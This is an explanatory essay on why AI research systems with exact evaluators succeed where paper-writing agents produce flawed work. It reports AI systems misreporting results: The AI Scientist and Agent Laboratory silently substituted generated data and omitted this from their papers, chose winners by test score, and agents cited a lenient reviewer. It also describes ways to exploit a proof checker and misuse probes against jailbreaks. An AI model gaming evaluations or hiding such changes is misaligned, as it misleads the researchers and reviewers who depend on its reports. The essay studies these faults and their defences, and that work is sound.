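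The graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The agents debugged their own equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, so coding ability wasn't the reason for the rejections. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' performance was a big improvement on the crashes of the 2024 system, though they also had hundreds of times the budget per paper.

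The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy.

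Both agents also stopped with more than half of their language-model budget unspent, even though their own reviews still recommended rejection. Both papers were over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The agents showed little sign of cheating and tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. For example, the personas agent gave a rival method the same amount of training as its own, and reported that the result overturned its paper's main claim. This is a clear advance on describing a worse result as an improvement, although honest reporting doesn't make up for a weak experiment.

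The graders did find some results interesting. One, from the personas project, concerned emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly in many other situations. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this broad effect. This could be a useful lead for alignment researchers, but it didn't answer the question the agent had been given.

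### Criticism that the agents couldn't use

Each agent could send its paper to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. It objected to the inference that Nguyen criticised, writing that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage".

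In FunSearch, a low score makes the search less likely to build on a program. Here, the agents kept the same project, narrowing its claims and adding caveats until the text was defensible, although they needed better data or a different approach. The reviews also mixed fatal problems with many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

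Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be good enough to help train better research agents. But, as they admit, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well. Their experiment can't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders weren't neutral. They knew an AI system had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and co-authored the study. Bias might explain a difference between a weak accept and a weak reject, but it seems less likely to explain a 1 out of 6 for a paper that exceeds the page limit and draws a general conclusion from a handful of failures.

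To test whether a different agent would do better, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

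## Why did the flaws get past reviewers?

The overlap between training and test data in the accepted workshop paper was easy to find in the code, but reviewers mostly judge the manuscript. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this and similar faults in paper-writing systems and asked whether an auditor could detect them from the paper alone. They tested the 2025 version of The AI Scientist, using OpenAI's o3-mini to write its code, and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that can also run the whole process without human help.

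They looked for four faults:

- choosing benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods) that make a method look good
- using test data during training, known as data leakage
- reporting only the most flattering measure of performance
- trying several methods on the test data and reporting whichever did best

### An invented task

Language models are trained on so much of the internet that a good result on a familiar dataset may come from memorisation. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task in which each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as "there are exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "the number of squares is even".

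The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, then write a paper about it. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew how hard each dataset was and how high a legitimate score could go.

### Choosing benchmarks and measures

To test for the first fault, the researchers had each system choose four of 20 datasets, which had random five-letter names and appeared in random order. The only clue to a dataset's difficulty was its earlier best score, which the researchers had set higher for easier datasets.

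When The AI Scientist was given these scores, 47.1% of its dataset choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% without the scores. Choosing without regard to difficulty would give about 20% from each level. These percentages include only research ideas that named a dataset, which was 350 of 1,000 ideas with the scores and 308 of 1,000 without.

This looks like cherry-picking, but the instructions may have encouraged it, since they required the system to explain how its chosen datasets suited its "algorithm's strengths". Easy datasets were also a poor choice for showing a large improvement, because they had the highest scores to beat. Agent Laboratory did not choose by difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

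To test for misuse of measures, Luo and colleagues defined two versions of accuracy. Both have the form

Σ *c<sub>i</sub>* × (1 if example *i* is correct, otherwise 0) / Σ *c<sub>i</sub>*,

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of different shapes in example *i* for one version and the number of different colours for the other. The researchers then flipped 30% of the test labels on examples with all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or did the same with colours. A system that picked flattering measures would report only the higher score.

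Neither system consistently reported only the higher score. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten where the flipped labels had made it the lower one. When they listed the colour-weighted score first, it usually reported both. It reported only the higher score in three of those runs, too few to suggest a strategy. The AI Scientist reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used other measures. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, although ignoring the requested measures is also a fault.

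### When the data changed

To detect data leakage, the researchers also flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random without telling the systems. Even a method that has learned the true rule can then score only 80% or 70%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. A higher score would suggest that the method had used the test labels.

Luo and colleagues found no such peeking in 20 runs of each system, but five of The AI Scientist's runs exceeded the accuracy limit. The system reported 100% accuracy in three of them, although the limit was 80% in two and 70% in the other. In all five, it had used only part of the dataset or generated a new one, and the finished papers sometimes omitted this. A random part of the original data would still contain flipped labels, so the perfect scores probably came from new data.

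Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose this in either paper. One of these runs scored 71% on part of a dataset where flipped labels limit the score to 70% overall. That could be luck, since the share of flipped labels varies between subsets. For a random sample of 1,000 examples, the limit would typically move by about 1.4 percentage points.

In the other run, the reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's log for creating new data was faster training or prototyping. This is a sensible way to test code, but the result then went into a paper about a different dataset. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes the same problem in research agents more generally. When an experiment is difficult to run, an agent may silently use less data, fewer training steps or even a model with random weights, and the program still finishes and prints a plausible number.

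### Choosing the winner by its test score

Machine-learning researchers normally use validation data to choose between methods and keep the test data for one final measurement. If they choose by test score instead, part of the chosen method's score is due to luck, as it is in any search with noisy scores.

Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and selected five experiments from each. Within a project, the five had the same order from best to worst on training, validation and test data. The researchers ran the system's own selection step on them to see which experiment it would choose. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and repeated the selection. With ten repetitions per project, this gave 200 choices for each column of the table:

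| Rank on training and validation data | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, reversed | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The test scores influenced which experiments both systems chose. The AI Scientist never chose the worst experiment in the original column but chose it 49% of the time in the reversed column. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, but the effect is still clear.

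The reversed scores are artificial. In real projects, the experiment with the best validation score rarely has the worst test score, so the table exaggerates how often this fault would change the winner. But it does show that both systems use test scores to choose the winner. A reader of the finished paper sees only the winning experiment, and its test score can be measured correctly even though luck helped that experiment win.

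### Auditing the logs as well as the paper

A trace log records everything a research system ran, including the trials its paper leaves out. Luo and colleagues tested how much these logs help by using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The prompt named the fault and listed signs of it, which made the auditor's job easier than an ordinary reviewer's.

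| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

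With only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing, passing 56% of the sound projects and 53% of the faulty ones. With the logs and code as well, it passed 70% of the sound projects and 22% of the faulty ones. If one project in ten is sound, the false-acceptance formula implies that about 10% of the projects that pass the paper-only audit are sound, compared with 26% when the auditor also has the logs and code.

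That's a real improvement, but the false alarms add up. Suppose a project has none of the four faults and the auditor checks for each separately. If the auditor's mistakes are independent, the project passes all four checks only 23% of the time. The auditor could help people decide which projects to examine, but it isn't accurate enough to reject papers by itself.

The benefit of the logs also depends partly on how the researchers built the test. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers planted them by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data, then edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If they left it alone, the auditor had nothing to find there, so its poor result was inevitable.

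The comparison still has some value, because real leakage can be just as invisible in a paper. But the gains for benchmark choice (about 15 percentage points) and for choosing by test score (about 17) may be a better guide to what logs add in practice. The published prompt for choosing by test score ends with a question about data leakage, which looks like a copying mistake. If the auditor received that wording, a corrected prompt might do better.

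Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Well-organised logs may help more, though auditors still can't find a fault that the system never logged. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents looked for incorrect claims among 50 from the DiscoveryAgent system's research and 50 from each of two other systems. The agents were less accurate on claims from the other two systems, whose logs contained the evidence but scattered it across separate experiments. The result is only suggestive, because DiscoveryAgent's developers ran the test themselves and the claims were different for each system.

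### What the Automated Reviewer's approval is worth

The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer works from the finished paper, and Luo and colleagues' auditor did little better than chance when it worked from the same material. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that a conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in a 2021 study. Lu and colleagues consider the two comparable because both have a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the accepted papers and rejected 48% of the rejected ones, while the human reviewers accepted 48% and rejected 83%.

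The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the good papers, but it also accepted about half of the rejected ones, roughly the same share as random decisions did. It has some skill, because random decisions that accepted 83% of the good papers would also accept 83% of the bad ones, but it is much too lenient. Averaging its results on the two groups hides this leniency, which matters a lot if the reviewer has to filter papers written by a machine.

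The formula gives the share of good papers among those that each reviewer accepts. "Good" here means only that the conference would accept the paper:

| Good papers among all submissions | Among those the Automated Reviewer accepts | Among those human reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (as in the 2025 test) | 56% | 69% |
| 10% | 15% | 24% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

Leniency also helps anyone who generates many papers and keeps those that pass. If a system writes three papers that all deserve rejection, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, at least one is accepted 89% of the time with the Automated Reviewer and 43% of the time with human reviewers.

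These numbers are rough. The human figures come from a different conference and year, and the 52% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The numbers also measure agreement with human decisions rather than whether a paper is correct, since conferences reject sound papers for being dull and accept papers with hidden errors.

### Can AI reviewers find planted errors?

Planted errors are a more direct test. Researchers take a real paper, introduce a mistake and check whether an AI reviewer notices.

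In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) edited 133 accepted AI papers so that their results no longer supported their conclusions. One edit, to a paper whose method had improved accuracy by 5%, added a 7% improvement that no experiment had shown. For comparison, they also made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British.

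The study tested 12 automatic reviewers and compared each one's scores, share of positive comments and number of comments about soundness. The faulty reasoning had no significantly larger effect than the harmless edits on any of these. The study didn't check whether a review mentioned the planted error, so a reviewer could have caught a few without much change in the averages. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are also old.

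Newer models do much better. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them, including 85.2% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of the small changes to formulas and numbers. Six models together caught 83.3% of all the errors. The researchers examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be clear mistakes, so perfect scores may not be possible.

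Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got similar results in psychology. The best of 11 systems caught 71 of 100 planted errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93.

How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model and its instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), the best systems caught 71% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Two smaller models trained specifically for reviewing caught less than 3%. With the same one-sentence prompt on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%.

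Access to tools didn't help unless the reviewer used them. With the short prompt, the agent Claude Code wrote no checking programs and caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 longer Python scripts and caught 61.0%. None of these studies tested the Automated Reviewer, and their results vary too much to assume that it would do as well as the best systems.

### Too many comments

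A reviewer can catch more errors by making more comments. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were right. Nguyen and colleagues' best system averaged about 16 comments even on papers with awards, high citation counts or high review scores, compared with 22 on weaker ones. Someone still has to decide which comments are correct and which are serious enough to justify rejecting a paper.

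Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms by running the reviewers on papers without planted errors. For most systems, the judges found fewer than 10% of the comments clearly false, although 67% of the mathematical comments on the machine-learning papers were false. The judges were mostly language models too. These figures don't belong in the false-acceptance formula because they measure the share of comments that are false, not the share of bad papers that pass.

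*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review alongside human ones, for less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and people made all the decisions.

In a voluntary survey, 46.6% of the reviewers and committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions, but they suggest that AI reviews are more useful as an addition to human review than as a replacement.

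### What the paper leaves out

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of preregistration (a public plan that researchers file before a study) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. None of the systems flagged the possibility of unreported measures, which a careful reviewer would ask about.

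This is a small sample, but many of the faults that Luo and colleagues found are omissions too. A paper may not mention the experiments its system discarded or the dataset that the system replaced. Tests with planted errors usually measure whether a reviewer can find a mistake in the text. If a system generates easier data but its paper describes the original dataset, the text may be consistent. A better model might ask for the logs, but it would still need to read them to find out what the system had run.

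## Is the evaluator what makes the difference?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have produced results that anyone can check, while paper-writing systems have mostly produced papers with serious flaws. The evaluator is the obvious explanation, but these results don't come from an experiment in which everything else was the same. The two groups of systems also differ in other ways, and some of those differences flatter one group:

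| Difference | Examples | Group it flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | FunSearch used a 2023 model, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested used one from 2026 | Paper-writing systems |
| Money | $800 to $1,400 for a FunSearch experiment, under $15 for an early AI Scientist paper | Systems with an evaluator |
| Choice of problem | Users gave AlphaEvolve problems that a program can score | Systems with an evaluator |
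| Human help | Experts refined AlphaEvolve's evaluators, and people picked three of The AI Scientist's 37 manuscripts | Both |
| Reporting | Some developers publish only their successes | Whichever group hides more failures |

Differences in the language models can't explain the gap, because the systems that did worse used the stronger models. Money doesn't explain much of it either. Sander's record circle packings cost less than $30 in total, while the agents behind each of the two rejected papers had $3,000 to spend on their language model.

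The choice of problem is a much more serious confound. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object that a program can check. Systems like AlphaEvolve therefore work on an unusual minority of problems, some of which people had neglected. Success is also judged differently. A circle packing that is 0.005% better than the previous best is a record, whereas a paper has to convince reviewers that it is new, correct and worth reading.

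Selective reporting makes both groups look more successful than they are. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The evaluator does, however, keep selection from making the results themselves less reliable. A cap set that passes the evaluator is valid no matter how many failed searches go unreported. But in a paper-writing system, every extra attempt is another chance for a false claim to get past the reviewers, so selection also makes the published claims less reliable.

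### Erdős problems in ordinary language

Mathematics offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because similar language models write proofs both in ordinary language and in Lean. Researchers have applied many of these models to the same collection of problems, the hundreds of open questions posed by Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website.

A team at Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 of the problems that the website marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how a language model first checked the proofs, which were in ordinary language, and human experts then graded those that passed. The experts reached a clear verdict on 200 candidates:

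| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 mathematically correct candidates, only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Five of the 13 seem to be new solutions, and the other eight were for problems already solved in the literature. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

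All 200 candidates had already passed a learned judge. If Gemini produced one candidate for each of the 700 problems, at most 637 were bad and the judge passed at least 137 of those, a false acceptance rate of at least 21%. The judge still saved the experts a lot of work, since they had about 200 proofs to read instead of 700.

### Erdős problems in Lean

Adamczewski and Bloom also describe a search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose system tried to prove or disprove all 353 statements about Erdős problems that people had written in Lean by then. It settled nine statements from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those problems clearly resolved.

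The two searches had similar success rates. Gemini correctly answered the intended question for 13 of its 700 problems (1.9%), or 0.7% counting only new solutions, and the Lean search clearly resolved four problems from 353 statements (1.1%). These percentages are too rough to rank the systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a proof success rate, because it mixes new proofs with old ones and relies on the website's labels. The two searches also used different systems, and the problems that people had written in Lean may not be typical.

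The searches differ much more in how much work they left for people. After the Lean search, experts had nine valid proofs and only needed to decide what each one settled. After the Gemini search, they had to find 13 useful answers among 200 candidates, most of which were wrong. On this evidence, the proof checker does little to help a system find more solutions but makes them far easier to recognise.

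An evaluator isn't enough by itself. For their FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open conjectures they considered important. They gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per attempt. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 had the same evaluator and budget, and settled none.

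Astra settled three more in additional attempts, some with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the three was a question Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed multiple of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra proved that no such multiple exists.

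### How a proof checker resists exploits

A system could try to exploit a proof checker, as it could any evaluator. For example, it could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, add the conjecture as an axiom, or use Lean's "sorry" placeholder, which stands in for a missing proof.

Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator to block these tricks. Comparator works in four steps:

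1. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, separate from the machine on which the model worked.
2. It compares the submitted statement, and every definition the statement depends on, with a trusted copy.
3. It rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.
4. It rechecks the whole proof from the beginning with Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each step.

Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox, but that is much less to trust than a separate hand-written evaluator for every problem. An earlier benchmark of open problems had to drop two problems in July 2026 because their evaluators didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

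### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results, produced by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The same model produced both the results with Lean proofs and those without, so the collection might eventually show how much difference formal checking makes.

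In late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warns that some results without Lean proofs may have faults. It has promised to correct errors and add more Lean proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*), but Infobae credits outside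 experts.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

Even a full count of the errors wouldn't be a fair test of Lean's value, because OpenAI probably didn't choose at random which results to formalise. Some areas of mathematics are easier to write in Lean than others, and a failed attempt to formalise a proof can reveal that the proof is wrong. The results without Lean proofs may therefore have been weaker from the start.

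OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that OpenAI didn't release its prompts or the computing time for each problem, so outsiders can't tell how much people helped or how widely computing time varied around the average.

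### What a valid proof leaves open

When Lean accepts a proof, people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. One of the Erdős problems in the Lean search concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and the question remains open for a third.

A formal statement can also make a hard problem trivial. Vaught's conjecture is, roughly, that the number of countable structures satisfying a given set of axioms is either countable or as large as the number of points on a line. The continuum hypothesis is that no size lies between those two, so this version of the conjecture follows immediately if the hypothesis is assumed. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), which introduces a collection of open problems for AI systems, explains that its reviewers rejected the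 conjecture for the collection for this reason.

Mismatches can occur in prominent results too. In September 2026, OpenAI published a written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two proofs don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they did, the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is correct.

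OpenAI's next big claim came in October, when it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean proof establishes only "weak existence". The official description of the problem excludes weak existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but he quotes the exclusion directly. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle the argument, because Woit disputes what OpenAI says the theorem means.

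Passing a checker also doesn't show that a result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an example from October 2025. An OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions.

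An evaluator also can't measure whether a result is worth caring about. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams gives the example of a geologist who asks for the average colour of a rock on Earth. The question has an answer, but it probably isn't interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. They make an exception for a few famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

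Even an important and valid proof may be hard to learn from. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) was written because Aristotle, an AI system, had solved the problem in Lean and people found the result hard to read. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts are also hard to read, even though they are in ordinary language. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

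### Could better models make evaluators unnecessary?

Exact checks matter so much because good candidates are rare, and a better model makes them less rare. If the model is also a better judge, it lets fewer bad ones through. The false-acceptance formula shows how much these two changes could achieve together. Suppose a learned judge passes 90% of good candidates:

| Good share before the check | Good share of what passes if the judge accepts 20% of bad candidates | If it accepts 5% |
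|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 82% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

If a model is right nine times out of ten, even a mediocre judge is nearly as useful as an exact check. Human mathematics has long worked this way. Referees miss errors, but journals are still fairly reliable, probably because competent mathematicians seldom submit nonsense. If AI systems become as reliable as those mathematicians, insisting on an evaluator would restrict them to a small part of science for little benefit.

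There is some evidence for this view. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs in ordinary language. It used no tools, including Lean, as Asher (2025) noted on a Lean users' forum. On the hardest problem, it gave no answer instead of inventing one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. A system that detects its own failures removes many bad candidates before anyone has to check them.

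Better models may also be able to work with less informative evaluators. FunSearch left out theorem proving because it had no detailed score for proofs, but Astra settled open conjectures with a final check that only accepts or rejects a proof.

Models can also do much of the work of building a formal check. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI says its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours and needed another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. If this becomes routine, people could have an exact check for many more results without writing it themselves. Evaluators would be easier to build but still necessary, and Hansen's finding shows that someone would still have to compare the formal version with the written one.

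The table leaves out two problems. First, people tend to give stronger models harder questions, so the share of good candidates may not rise even as the models improve. Astra is far better at mathematics than the models of 2025, but it still failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures in its benchmark run. Second, a model and its judge may make the same mistakes. If both get a theorem wrong in the same way, the judge will accept nearly every proof that relies on that mistake, however low its average error rate is.

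The results so far don't show a clear trend. In January 2026, experts examined all 200 Gemini candidates and found flaws in 68.5% of them. OpenAI had withdrawn 0.4% of its manuscripts by the day after their October release. The gap between these rates isn't good evidence of progress, because OpenAI had chosen which manuscripts to release and outside review had barely started.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, provides better evidence. In its second round, the organisers ran four systems on ten problems whose solutions had never appeared in print or online. Thirty experts graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. This shows that current systems can often write an acceptable proof in ordinary language, but it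 took several systems to produce those proofs and a lot of expert time to identify them.

A direct test would give several generations of models the same open problems, once with Lean and once without it. Each model would label its output as a proof or a failed attempt, and experts would grade every claimed proof. If the need for an evaluator is shrinking, the share of claimed proofs in ordinary language that are wrong should fall towards zero, even on problems that each model usually fails to solve. First Proof has the expert grading and FrontierMath Erdős has the Lean proofs, but neither has both. So nobody knows, for example, how many of Astra's 66 failures would have become confident, wrong papers if it had been allowed to write in ordinary language.

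Outside mathematics, the evidence is weaker still. The best AI reviewer in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues missed 28% of the planted errors, worse than the 20% in the table. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' reviewers rightly kept recommending rejection, but the agents couldn't turn those objections into sound research.

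## What happened when alignment research was given an evaluator?

Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, small classifiers that help it detect misuse of its language model, Gemini. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers Gemini computes as it processes a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A second language model could screen requests instead, but it might double the cost of answering them. A probe adds very little cost because Gemini has already computed the activations.

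Anthropic has since used AI agents to look for training methods that make models less deceptive, less biased and harder to trick. In both companies' work, people chose the measurements and software did most of the searching.

### A search through 2,500 probe designs

AlphaEvolve's seed program was an attention probe, which gives every token in a request a score and a weight, then takes the weighted average of the scores. In a long request, the harmless text can outweigh the evidence of an attack. Suppose 100 tokens reveal an attack, and the probe gives each 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those 100 tokens have 99% of the total weight in a request of 1,000 tokens, but only 10% in a request of 900,000.

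AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. For each one, the evaluator trained a probe on short requests and measured how often the probe raised false alarms or missed attacks. It multiplied each error rate by a weight and took the largest result as the score, with lower scores being better. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on cybersecurity questions and 4 for missed attacks. False alarms on 0.1% of ordinary requests therefore counted as much as missing 5% of attacks. False alarms on ordinary requests were weighted so heavily because almost all real requests are harmless. These weights come from the paper's appendix, but according to its main text, the score left out false alarms on long prompts.

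The DeepMind team wrote this evaluator, using short attacks that cybersecurity experts had labelled. Early in the run, AlphaEvolve replaced the weighted average with a maximum, so one very suspicious token can raise the score of a request of any length. The team had designed a similar probe by hand. AlphaEvolve's final design keeps the maximum and adds several parts that are more complicated.

The table compares the seed, AlphaEvolve's final design and the hand-designed probe that the team chose for its further experiments:

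| | Seed | AlphaEvolve | Hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, long prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.23% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 9.98% | 9.74% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks, conversations | 35.91% | 32.05% | 26.25% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% | 2.41% |
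| Missed attacks, automated red-teaming | 43.39% | 27.61% | 42.46% |
| Test error | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |

The test error is a weighted average of these rates and two false-alarm rates on harmless cybersecurity questions. The rates reproduce the published test errors only if each kind of missed attack has a weight of 2, although the paper gives 5. With a weight of 5, the test error would be about 7.3% for the seed and 4.2% for the other two probes, so the ranking is the same with either weight.

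Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They estimated that if they repeated this process, AlphaEvolve's probe would beat the seed more than 96% of the time. The hand-designed probe would beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie.

The paper also reports that the search closed about half of the gap between the seed's test error and a perfect probe's. This figure comes from a graph of the search itself. In the final comparison, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, which closes 28% of the gap to zero.

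### What the probe's score left out

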